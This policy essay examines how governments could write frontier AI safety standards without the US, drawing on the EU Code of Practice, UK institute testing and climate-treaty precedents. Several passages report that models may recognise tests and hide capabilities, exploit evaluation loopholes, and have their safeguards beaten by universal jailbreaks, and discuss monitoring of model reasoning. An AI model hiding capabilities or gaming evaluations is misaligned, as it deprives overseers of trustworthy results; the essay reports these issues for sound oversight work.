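Drug regulators can check a proposed standard against the files of every company that has applied to them. Governments writing AI standards without the US government have no such files, and most of the models they want to test belong to American companies. This is a handicap, but its size depends on what makes a standard good.

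### Four ways to check a standard

The most important check is whether the test measures the risk that the standard names. A written biology exam is easy to run and score, but it can overstate the risk that a model will help someone grow a dangerous virus. That person may know the textbook and still fail at the laboratory bench, so a model that does well on the exam could give them little practical help. A test can also understate the risk, because some models can tell when they are being tested and may hide what they can do.

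Two competent evaluators should also get the same result from the same model. Scores change when one team allows more attempts, provides better tools or grades the answers differently. If a standard doesn't specify these settings, a developer can pick the evaluator whose settings give the result it wants.

A requirement should be specific enough that a company could break it. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how developers edit their own safety frameworks, describes an edit that made one rule impossible to break. The original said that the safety case, a written argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated through red-teaming" (simulated attacks). The revised version said that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary".

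The last check is whether a standard is out of date for current models. The EU AI Act presumes that a model belongs in its strictest category if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) reports that about 33 models had passed that threshold by July 2025. The experts drafting the detailed rules had expected the rules to cover only 5 to 15 companies.

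### A test for help with biological weapons

Suppose a group of governments wants developers to test every frontier model before release for whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. The people drafting the standard would have to complete five steps.

| Step | What the drafters need | Who has it | What they lose without Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Knowledge of who might try, and where such people get stuck | Intelligence and defense agencies in several countries, plus open research | American classified evidence |
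| Test questions | Virologists who can write tasks with answers that are hard to find online | Specialist nonprofits, universities, government institutes | Very little |
| A version without safeguards | A model that answers questions the public version refuses | Only the developer | The one government that could order an American developer to provide it |
| Threshold | A decision on how much help is too much | Each developer, for its own models | A rule that could bind all American developers |
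| Interpretation | Experts who can say whether a score means real help | Developers, government institutes, specialist testers | Comparison with secret American results |

Test writers use a **threat model** to decide which of the many steps between an idea and a weapon to ask about. The European Commission is paying for one that does not depend on American intelligence. In February 2026, a consortium led by the nonprofit FAR.AI won a three-year contract to produce risk scenarios, thresholds and tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The contract is with the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

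The consortium has no government weapons laboratory among its members, so it cannot easily check its scenarios against secret evidence. A European government could do some of that checking. Britain's defense laboratory at Porton Down, for example, has studied biological weapons for decades.

The **test questions** are the easiest part to replace, because the Commission and the US government are buying from the same specialists. SecureBio, a member of the consortium, had already won a contract for biological tests from CAISI, the US government's testing center (SecureBio (2026)). The Commission will get SecureBio's existing Virology Capabilities Test, some custom tests, and studies of how human experts do on the same tasks.

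These tests go out of date quickly. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored most of the expert virologists who had taken the Virology Capabilities Test. In a contract notice titled *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Commission asks for new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission". Secrecy keeps the questions out of the models' training data, but it also prevents outside scientists from checking whether the questions are good.

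Everyone depends on the developers for a version without safeguards. They already give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, but under voluntary agreements. Washington could order a developer to provide such a version to an agency, but so far it has asked instead. Drafting standards without Washington therefore means doing without a power that it is not using. The greater danger is that Washington will block access for others, as its June restrictions on Anthropic's models did.

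No government has published a threshold for help with biological weapons that all developers must use. The US government has not set one that others could adopt, since the tests under Trump's June order measure hacking ability.

Test results are hard to interpret because a high score on virology questions does not prove that a beginner could make a weapon. Evaluators can get better evidence from a human uplift study, which compares people who use the model with people who have only ordinary sources. Such studies are slow, and for ethical reasons the participants must work on harmless substitutes. American agencies might have secret evidence about whether success with a substitute predicts success with a real weapon. Without that evidence, the drafters would have to leave a wider safety margin.

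### How independent experts drafted the EU Code

The EU Code of Practice is the most detailed frontier safety standard written without the US government in charge. Formal European standards would have taken too long, so the AI Office asked 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. They included Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical safeguards, and two Stanford researchers, Rishi Bommasani and Anka Reuel. The experts were not allowed to have a financial interest in the outcome.

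About 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments took part in drafting the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), an initial consultation received 427 submissions, the first draft 354 and the second 336. Industry experts made up roughly a fifth of the participants, according to *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice at a Crucial Phase*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

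The rule on outside testing changed with each draft. The first, from November 2024, required signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before deployment, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*. Companies objected that this was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. In the second draft, a month later, the experts required outside assessors only in a few cases. In March 2025 they restored a general requirement, with an exception for models that were sufficiently safe. The Disruptive Competition Project, a blog run by a technology industry association, complained that legislators had rejected mandatory external assessments when they negotiated the Act.

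The requirement stayed in the final text of July 2025, with two exceptions. A developer can skip outside testing if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searches early and cannot find a qualified evaluator.

Other provisions became less precise. The experts gave every measure a performance indicator in the second draft and dropped all the indicators in the third. The third draft required protection against theft at level SL3 on a scale devised by the American research organization RAND. The final text lets each company define its own security goal, but the company must at least plan for attackers equivalent to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation.

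Five members of the European Parliament said that last-minute changes to the Code had removed public transparency provisions and weakened the rules on risk assessment, while an industry association still found it too prescriptive. The members also complained that most AI companies had reportedly seen the full final draft when Parliament had not, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

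Companies clearly influenced the text, but it did not get steadily weaker, since the requirements for outside testing were stronger in the final version than in the second draft. American expertise also reached the Code without the US government's involvement. The drafters used RAND's security scale and, in the second draft, cited cybersecurity standards from NIST, a US agency whose published standards anyone can use.

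### What the safety and security chapter requires

The Code's safety and security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to the most advanced models. Developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control; and manipulation of large numbers of people or important decision-makers.

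For each of these, the developer defines measurable levels of capability called risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and describes the safeguards each tier requires. It then tests the model and may go ahead only if it finds every risk acceptable, with a margin for things the tests may have missed. It must send the AI Office a report with its results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can then read what the model wrote instead of relying on a score.

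Many of the instructions are specific. Evaluators should usually have at least 20 business days and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They must try to draw out dangerous abilities at least as skillfully as the attackers in the scenario would. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and a death within ten.

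The chapter also meets the checks above by requiring that tests be reproducible and that evaluators be able to show that results hold outside the test environment. On paper, this is a better standard than the Paris Declaration or anything the US government has published.

The Code's main weakness is its threshold for acceptable risk. Developers set it themselves, as CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, pointed out. They have to set it in advance, which makes it harder to change just before a release. But companies with different limits can all comply with the Code, a gap it shares with the Paris Declaration.

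A developer can also weaken its framework later. *Silent Revision* describes how OpenAI revised its framework so that models derived from one below its "High" threshold would ordinarily need no additional safety measures. OpenAI did not mention the change in its twelve-item list of revisions. The Code now requires signatories to describe how and why they have changed their frameworks, but these descriptions could also omit important changes, so someone at the AI Office has to compare the old and new versions line by line.

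National security law could also limit what that official sees. Developers may redact their reports to the AI Office when their own country's law requires it. If CAISI found in a classified test that a model could help make a weapon, the AI Office might never learn of it. The drafters suggest one possible method, "proxy evaluations for classified materials", which are tests that use unclassified substitutes.

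The Code has aged fairly well because its drafters mostly ask for state-of-the-art methods without naming particular tests. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that its list of capabilities and sources of risk closely matches the problems that AI agents pose, including collusion between AI systems. But someone has to decide what the state of the art is. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows that in June 2026, nearly a year after the final text, the AI Office was still asking experts which qualifications an external evaluator should have. The drafters had asked the Commission for an AI safety unit of 100 people and for regular reviews, perhaps every two years.

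### The British institute's access to American models

Britain's AI Security Institute has no enforcement powers, yet American developers let it test their models. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. By December 2025, the British institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems, including their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

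Some of the UK AI Security Institute's findings are useful to anyone writing a standard for safeguards. Its testers looked for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting around a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, about a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. A standard could require safeguards to withstand a set number of hours of expert effort, which is much more specific than requiring them to be "robust".

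The institute has also studied whether people can still monitor what models do. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers scan this text for signs of deception or other bad behavior. In May 2026, the institute used 25 expert interviews to map ways oversight could get worse (UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*).

This kind of work can keep a standard current. For example, a rule that developers must monitor their models' reasoning is useful only while people can read that reasoning, so drafters need to know early if it is becoming less readable. The EU Code's drafters partly foresaw this and listed less readable reasoning among the changes a developer could report to the AI Office.

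The institute's access to models is insecure because a developer can withdraw its consent and the US government can forbid the developer to share a model with foreigners. The European Commission has a stronger position, at least for models on the European market, because the AI Act lets it evaluate general-purpose models to check compliance.

### Joint tests by the evaluation network

The evaluation network has tested whether institutes in different countries can get the same results. In its November 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. The members ran the tests on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and documented their methods for comparison (International Network of AI Safety Institutes). They found that small differences in method and in how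 each team hosted the model could change the scores. A standard that specifies only the test questions would therefore fail the second check.

The next two exercises had different leaders. Singapore, Japan and Britain led a study of whether models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. The teams tested two open models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages. Safeguards varied by language and type of harm. AI graders and human reviewers judged some answers differently, so a score can depend on the grader.

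The third exercise, published in July 2025, covered AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The teams looked at fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025)). They mainly wanted to learn how to test agents consistently, since an agent can take a different route to the same goal each time.

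The United States is not on the published participant lists for the last two exercises. The remaining members moved on to harder subjects, which is good evidence that they can develop shared methods without it. But none of the three exercises dealt with biological weapons, where American secrets would matter most. The results also concern testing methods, so they do not show a regulator which models are safe.

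### The International AI Safety Report 2026

A standard should reflect what researchers know, and the most thorough international summary of that knowledge came out in February 2026 without the US government's backing. Yoshua Bengio led the more than 100 experts who wrote it, including some at American universities. A panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations advised them, and AISI provided the secretariat. The report covers AI's capabilities and risks, and how well companies and governments can manage those risks.

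Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems* describes the report's warning that pre-release test results increasingly failed to predict how models behave in real use, partly because models could distinguish tests from deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations. The report also says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give beginners meaningful help with biological weapons. A standard needs to tell developers what to do when they must make a decision before they know how to interpret the results.

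The report recommends no particular rules, so it cannot serve as a standard by itself. Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. The report said agents could complete software tasks that take a person about 30 minutes, but by December the strongest agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

### The first European standard for the AI Act

Formal standards have been much slower. The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, released its draft quality management standard for comment in October 2025. CEN and CENELEC approved it in mid-2026 as EN 18286, the first standard under the Act. Companies have been able to use it to show compliance since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system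 for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

The standard covers how an organization manages AI systems throughout their life, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. Consumer representatives took part in the drafting from the start (CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*). Existing international standards did not match the AI Act's list of duties, so the committee had to follow the law's structure.

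EN 18286 is mainly for providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and the EU has postponed most of the rules on those systems until December 2027. It contains no test for a frontier model and no threshold for dangerous capabilities. It took three years, while the Code took eleven months, so the Commission was right to use a code for frontier AI. The drafters intended the Code to serve until there was a formal standard, which nobody has written yet.

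American participation would probably not have made the committee much faster. ISO and the IEC are also slow, and so is ICH, even though the FDA participates fully.

### How much CAISI can fill the gap

CAISI's work makes the White House's absence less damaging. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. The agreements it signed with developers that month allow tests in classified environments (Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026)), and its older agreements continue on updated terms. Few institutes can combine that access with classified knowledge about weapons.

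Other governments can use CAISI's published methods, as the network did for its Seoul guide, and CAISI's staff can warn colleagues in those governments about poor test designs. The staff cannot share classified results with the whole network, and the developers' agreements are with the US government. CAISI can therefore improve the test questions and the procedure in the biological example. It does much less for the threat model, and it cannot set the threshold, which is a political decision.

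The record so far suggests that other governments can write good standards for most of what a frontier developer does: how it tests, who checks the tests, what it reports and how quickly. The EU Code already covers much of this, and AISI can produce evidence to keep it up to date. Standards for biological and other weapons risks will be somewhat worse without American intelligence, although allied weapons experts and wider safety margins can partly make up for its absence.

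The largest gap is the lack of shared thresholds, and the US government's absence explains little of it. The EU had legal authority, independent experts and eleven months, but still let each company choose its own limits. Governments that want a better standard could start by agreeing on a public limit for one risk and paying someone to revise the test whenever new models make it too easy.

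## Climate agreements the United States left or opposed

A good test method is of little use if developers ignore it. Since the 1990s, other governments have written climate rules that the US government would not accept, so climate diplomacy provides long-running evidence on whether such rules are adopted. Sometimes the US government stayed away, but twice, over planes and then ships, it tried to stop the rules from working.

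### The Kyoto Protocol

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialized countries, averaging about 5 percent below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012. American negotiators pressed for emissions trading, in which a country or company that cuts more than it must can sell the difference to one that cuts less. The United States already had such a market for the sulfur pollution that causes acid rain. European governments were skeptical, but the treaty included emissions trading.

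The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol in late 1998 but never ratified it, according to *United States non-cooperation and the Paris agreement* (Urpelainen and Van de Graaf, 2017). President Clinton did not send the treaty to the Senate, which had voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against the kind of agreement he was negotiating. In 2001, President George W. Bush announced that he would not ratify the protocol.

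Bush's refusal to ratify nearly kept the treaty from taking effect. At least 55 countries had to ratify it, including industrialized countries that had produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36 percent and Russia for about 17, so once the United States refused, the other countries could not reach 55 percent without Russia. To keep the remaining countries in, negotiators let Japan, Canada and Russia count more of the carbon that their forests absorb toward their targets. Russia ratified in November 2004, a few months after the EU agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and the treaty took effect in February 2005.

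Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen calculated in 2016 that all 36 countries that took part fully in the Kyoto Protocol had met their targets, nine of them only by using credits. Together the countries emitted about 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their combined limit. But about 2.2 billion of that came from "hot air", mostly the spare allowances of former Soviet-bloc countries whose heavy industry had collapsed in the 1990s, so the treaty itself probably reduced emissions much less than the totals suggest.

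The American absence also gave other countries an excuse. Urpelainen and Van de Graaf write that China and India found it a convenient cover for their own growing emissions. Canada left the treaty in 2011 once it was clear it would miss its target, according to Climate Strategies' *Assessing the US retreat from the Paris Agreement*, and its environment minister complained that Kyoto did not cover the United States or China. Meanwhile, American carbon emissions from energy fell 14 percent between 2007 and 2016 without any binding target, helped by a recession and a shift from coal to gas and wind.

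Washington took the idea of emissions trading to Kyoto and then abandoned it, but the EU, once skeptical, opened its own carbon market in 2005. Governments handed out too many permits, and in 2007 the price fell almost to zero. By 2024, after several reforms, emissions from the power plants and factories the market covers were about half their 2005 level, partly because of subsidies for renewable energy. California opened a similar market in 2013, so the idea returned to the United States through a state government. The EU has also adopted an American idea in AI, where its Code of Practice uses a security scale borrowed from RAND.

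### The Paris Agreement exits

Under the next treaty, the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country writes its own pledge, reports on it and submits a new one every five years, but has no legal duty to meet its pledges. According to *Paris Agreement on Climate Change*, the American government had spent five years building support for this "pledge-and-review" system, including in a small group with China. Brookings' *An America not in Paris* explains that negotiators chose a non-binding structure largely so that President Obama could join without the Senate's approval.

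The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, and it took effect in November 2020. President Biden rejoined in February 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026. That month he also ordered the government to leave the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, and the 1992 UN climate convention, the parent treaty of Kyoto and Paris. Leaving the convention takes a year from formal notice. Fiorino (2026) sees the second Paris exit as part of a wider retreat that includes leaving the World Health Organization.

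Supporters of setting AI standards without the United States point out that a future president could join the Paris Declaration without the Senate. As has happened with climate agreements, the next president could leave just as easily. A group that weakens a text to attract the United States may therefore be left with the weaker text and without U.S. participation.

Urpelainen and Van de Graaf predicted in 2017 that other countries would not weaken their pledges after the first American exit. Governments had chosen their pledges for domestic reasons, such as cleaner air, energy security and new industries, which an American exit did not change. The cost of solar power had also fallen by more than 60 percent between 2009 and 2016. Urpelainen and Van de Graaf worried more about climate finance, the money that rich countries promise to poorer ones, because other donors could not easily replace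 the American share.

No other country followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement. In late 2020, the EU raised its 2030 emissions target, and China, Japan and South Korea announced net-zero goals. Trump refused to pay the remaining $2 billion of a $3 billion American pledge to the Green Climate Fund, the main UN fund for climate finance.

A more pessimistic answer comes from Sælen, Hovi and colleagues, in *How US withdrawal might influence cooperation under the Paris climate agreement*, published in 2020. They simulated 162 actors, with the EU as one, that set new pledges every five years. In simplified form, each actor follows this rule:

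pledge = w + r × (P + D) / 2

*w* is what the country would do regardless of others, *P* is what others promise, weighted by how much the country believes them, and *D* is what others have recently delivered. The reciprocity parameter, *r*, ranges from 0 to 1. If *r* is 0.5 and a country sees everyone else's efforts rise by one percentage point, it raises its own by half a point.

Nobody knows the true values, so Sælen and colleagues ran more than a million combinations of possible values. They compared a United States that never left with one that delayed its cuts by four years (one Trump term) or ten (two consecutive terms). The table gives the share of runs in which the world stayed within a generous estimate of the emissions budget for 2°C of warming.

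| | US stays | US away for one term | US away for two terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries never weaken a pledge | 0.64% | 0.33% | 0.12% |
| Countries may weaken a pledge | 0.47% | 0.23% | 0.08% |

These figures are not probabilities, because the runs include many implausible combinations. The comparison across each row is more informative and shows that even a temporary exit roughly halves the number of successful runs. The effect depends on reciprocity (*r*). When *r* is zero, an American exit barely matters outside the United States. When it is very high, a ten-year American delay eventually delays the whole world by about a decade. In the runs where countries respond strongly to each other, the loss from other countries' weaker efforts exceeds the loss from American emissions after about 20 years.

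The model leaves out companies, cities and American states. It also assumes that countries do more when others do more, while many economic models assume that they would do less. Neither scenario exactly matches what happened, because Trump's two terms were not consecutive. Still, the model shows that optimists have to believe countries act mainly for their own reasons.

For AI, this is more plausible for some parts of a standard than for others. A developer gains from knowing whether its own model is dangerous, whatever its competitors do, so testing depends little on others doing the same. But if a developer delays a release, competitors can take its customers in the meantime, which is why Altman wanted an international forum to guard against racing. An American absence should therefore do little harm to shared tests but much more to shared limits.

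It is too early to judge the second exit. Van Coppenolle argues that it could lead to a more robust and engaged Paris Agreement. The annual climate talks in Turkey in November 2026 failed, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). Their failure is weak evidence that the American exit was to blame, because the talks also collapsed in The Hague in 2000, when the United States took full part.

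Sælen and colleagues cite a 2017 argument by Luke Kemp that a reluctant United States might do less damage outside the Paris Agreement than inside it, where it could obstruct the rules. Urpelainen and Van de Graaf distinguish legal withdrawal from non-cooperation, which they treat as a range from doing nothing to active resistance. US opposition to climate rules for planes and ships is an example of active resistance.

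### The law against Europe's airline rule

From January 2012, the EU required every airline that used its airports to hold carbon permits for the whole flight, including the part over the Atlantic or the United States. American airlines sued, but the EU's highest court ruled against them in December 2011. Access to European airports was worth more to them than the permits cost, so they said they would comply under protest, and several added a surcharge of a few dollars to their tickets.

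The House of Representatives passed the European Union Emissions Trading Scheme Prohibition Act in October 2011, the Senate passed it in September 2012, and President Obama signed it that November. The act told the secretary of transportation to bar American airlines from taking part in the EU scheme if doing so was in the public interest. If the secretary had done so, airlines covered by the scheme could have faced penalties whichever law they obeyed.

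The EU backed down two weeks before Obama signed the bill, when the European Commission proposed to "stop the clock" and exempt flights to and from countries outside Europe while governments worked on a global scheme. The EU has since extended the exemption several times, but the rule still covers flights within Europe.

The American law was one of several pressures. China forbade its airlines to join without permission, India told its airlines not to cooperate, and European officials feared losing Airbus orders. The American bill passed with support from both parties, and the president who signed it favored action on climate change, so hostility to foreign rules on American companies predates Trump.

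Governments gave up a strict regional rule for Corsia, a weak global scheme that lets airlines pay for emission cuts elsewhere. Gabbatiss (2025) notes in *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero* that critics often call Corsia ineffective and reliant on cheap offsets.

### The shipping vote

Shipping produces about 3 percent of global emissions, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency with 176 member states, writes the industry's international rules. In 2023, its members set a target of net-zero emissions by around 2050. Their plan for meeting it, the Net-Zero Framework, would require large ships to use steadily cleaner fuel. By 2028, a ship would have to cut the emissions intensity of its fuel by 4 percent to meet a lower target and 17 percent to meet an upper one. By 2035, the required cuts would rise to 30 and 43 percent. Missing the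 lower target would cost $380 per tonne, and falling between the two would cost $100 per tonne. Gabbatiss reports an estimate that the payments would bring $11–12 billion a year into a new IMO fund to reward clean ships and help poorer countries.

In April 2025, the United States walked out of talks on carbon emissions from shipping and urged others to follow. It threatened "reciprocal measures" to offset any fees on American ships, according to Marine Link's *US Withdraws From Carbon Talks on Shipping, Urges Others to Follow* (2025). Two days later, the other members voted 63 to 16 to approve the framework, with the EU, China, India and Brazil in favor. Gabbatiss judged that the American absence "did not overtly upend the talks", partly because the United States is not one of the biggest players in shipping.

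Washington then returned to oppose the framework. In August, four cabinet secretaries warned in the US Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* that the government would "not hesitate to retaliate" if other members did not support its position. On 10 October, a week before the final decision, the administration said it was considering measures against the framework's supporters, including visa restrictions (Mcarthur, 2025, *US Rejects UN’s Global Carbon Tax Proposal*).

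The members did not vote on adoption because, on 17 October, they passed a Saudi motion to adjourn for a year by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions and eight delegations absent (Lloyd's List's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year*). China and India, which had supported the framework in April, voted for the delay. Japan, South Korea, and the EU members Greece and Cyprus had also supported the framework but abstained on the delay, so the EU did not vote as a bloc (CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework*).

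It is hard to say how much of this shift the American threats caused. Saudi Arabia had also lobbied hard. The motion needed only a simple majority, and because it was procedural, 27 delegations that could not have voted on adoption were able to vote on it, according to Mongabay's *Nations delay vote on shipping decarbonization rules after fierce US resistance* (2025). The campaign group Seas At Risk, in *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation*, cautions that some countries that voted for delay or abstained did not oppose the framework, but were under political or economic pressure or unsure what the vote would lead to. Still, the same opponents had mustered only 16 votes in April, when the United States was absent, so the American campaign probably explains a large part of the difference.

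IMO members have since moved from delaying the framework toward weakening it. After a meeting in spring 2026, the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said that the talks were "back on track". But when members met again in London in December, they agreed on an outline for a new text instead of holding the special session at which they could have adopted the framework. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the new text would replace the two targets with a single one that splits in two at a later, unspecified date. It would also let a company that missed its target invest in green shipping projects and earn a return, so the company could in effect profit from breaking the limit. Saudi Arabia and Iraq were among the countries that backed this idea.

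Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that the earliest starting date is now 2029, with ships having to comply from 2030. The United States has proposed a voluntary reward scheme. Dominguez said he did not want to force a vote at the expense of unity, since members would have to cooperate on the detailed rules afterwards. His reasoning is understandable, but it lets a stubborn minority block a rule that most members want. Carbon Brief reports that most members, including China, still backed the original framework.

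Industry support did not save the framework either. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, wanted a global price on emissions and was disappointed by both delays. Its members need to know the rules before they spend billions on ships that will last about 25 years. Some are investing anyway, and Gao notes that many new ships can run on two kinds of fuel, but biofuels made up only 1.2 percent of reported fuel use in 2025. AI developers who ask for international standards are in a similar position, since their support makes a standard easier to write but does not make their government accept it.

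Since 2024, the EU has charged ships for emissions through its own carbon market as a condition of using its ports. Shipowners want a global rule to replace such regional charges so they do not pay twice. The failure in London has therefore left them with more of the regional charges they wanted to avoid.

### Trade penalties and climate clubs

Supporters of a climate agreement can also threaten countries outside it. In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus published a model of a "climate club", whose members adopt a minimum carbon price and charge the same small tariff on all imports from countries outside the club. The club addresses free riding, in which a country benefits from other countries' emissions cuts without making its own.

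Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and tested carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 per ton, with tariffs from zero to 10 percent. Without a tariff, no club that cut emissions substantially was stable, because members did better by leaving. With a carbon price of $25, a tariff of about 3 percent was enough to bring almost every region in, since losing a little trade cost more than cutting emissions. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff did not bring every region in.

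The tariff works in the model partly because no country retaliates. Nordhaus wanted governments to change international trade law to allow such tariffs and prohibit retaliation against them. In the airline and shipping disputes, governments acted because of retaliation or the fear of it. *The effectiveness of climate clubs under Donald Trump* (Sprinz, Sælen and colleagues, 2017) uses a related model and finds that the lack of American leadership significantly constrains such clubs, whether or not the United States might later follow.

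Penalties imposed by a club for AI safety would also do more harm to its own members. A country that taxes American steel can buy steel elsewhere, and the tariff may even help its own producers. A country that shuts out American AI models would leave its own hospitals and businesses with weaker models or Chinese ones. A milder penalty, such as denying government contracts to models without an independent evaluation, would do less harm at home but put less pressure on the developer.

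### Emissions everywhere, developers in one country

Climate treaties could work in part without the United States because other countries produce most emissions. The U.S. share of the world's greenhouse gas emissions was 13.7 percent in 2013, according to Urpelainen and Van de Graaf. Frontier AI development is far more concentrated in the United States. If every government except the U.S. government adopted a safety standard, most leading developers would still be based in a country that did not require it.

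Partial success also helps less in AI safety than in climate policy. Each ton of carbon that a country does not emit reduces warming a little, whatever its neighbors do, but if nine developers guard their models well and the tenth does not, an attacker can use the tenth developer's model. Google's and Meta's absence from the Paris Declaration is therefore more serious than the absence of two medium-sized emitters from a climate treaty.

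Voluntary standards are easier to adopt in AI than in climate policy because AI development is concentrated in a few companies. Changing a country's emissions means changing millions of cars, boilers and factories. Three signatures in Paris covered Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and a few dozen people at each company could decide how to test its next model. American states and cities tried to bypass the US government on climate, but no climate agreement could have done so as easily.

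The same concentration would help a government that wanted to stop them. The United States had little direct power over world shipping, so it had to threaten other countries with visa restrictions and sanctions, but it needed only one law for American airlines. US restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 took effect within a day. A law or directive that barred developers from giving foreign evaluators access to unreleased models would reach only a handful of companies.

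*Who Gets to Tax the Seas?* (Zaritsky and Patrick, 2026) argues that the United States objects to the shipping framework mainly because it imposes taxes that the US Treasury neither collects nor spends. The cost was small, at about $15 per American a year by 2030. The airline rule provoked a similar objection because it charged American companies for emissions outside European airspace. A shared method for testing AI models collects no money and makes no claim over American territory, so it is less likely to provoke such a campaign than fines or compulsory inspections. The administration has already pressed the EU over AI rules that carry fines.

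The US government was already threatening countermeasures when it left the shipping talks in April 2025, and it escalated to threats of visa restrictions after the other members had approved a binding text. The Senate passed the airline bill after the European rule had started to apply. The US government has not campaigned this way against the Paris Declaration so far, but the declaration contains little for it to oppose.

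## Will developers follow standards their own government rejects?

American airlines were prepared to follow Europe's carbon rule, under protest, until the US government gave them a way to avoid it. American AI developers face a similar choice over the EU AI Act. The Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it trained the model, so a developer in San Francisco must comply or stop selling in the EU.

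A developer that obeys EU rules in Europe might also apply them to its Brazilian or American users. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, offered an explanation in a 2012 article and a 2020 book, both called *The Brussels Effect*. In the *de facto* version, a company applies the EU rule everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making two. In the *de jure* version, other governments copy the rule, sometimes because companies that already follow it want their competitors at home to bear the same cost. According to *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, Bradford found the effect in competition policy, environmental standards, health and safety, data protection and rules on online hate speech.

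Bradford argues that the Brussels Effect needs five conditions. The market must be so large that companies will not give it up. The regulator must be able to write and enforce rules, and those rules must be stricter than the ones elsewhere. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. It must also be impractical or too expensive for companies to make a separate version for that market, which Bradford calls non-divisibility.

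Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied a version of these conditions to the draft AI Act a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They tentatively expected both kinds of Brussels effect for parts of the Act. They were most confident about "high-risk" products such as medical devices and some software for managing workers. They thought the effect might extend to "foundation models", their term for general-purpose models, because developers would want products built on their models to meet EU requirements by default. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also from 2022, predicted only a limited Brussels effect.

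The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, so nobody can yet test Siegmann and Anderljung's main prediction. The Act's duties for general-purpose models, which were not in the Commission's original draft, have applied since August 2025.

### A large market and a small regulator

The EU easily meets the first condition, with about 450 million people and many business customers. But developers are often short of computing power, so a company that could sell the capacity it withdrew from Europe to customers in Asia would lose less by leaving than its European sales suggest.

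The second condition is more doubtful. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU to have high regulatory capacity, and the Commission does have strong legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). But the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when those powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The EU Code of Practice's drafters had asked for 100. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser and can call on a panel of outside scientists, but most of the evidence it sees comes from the developers.

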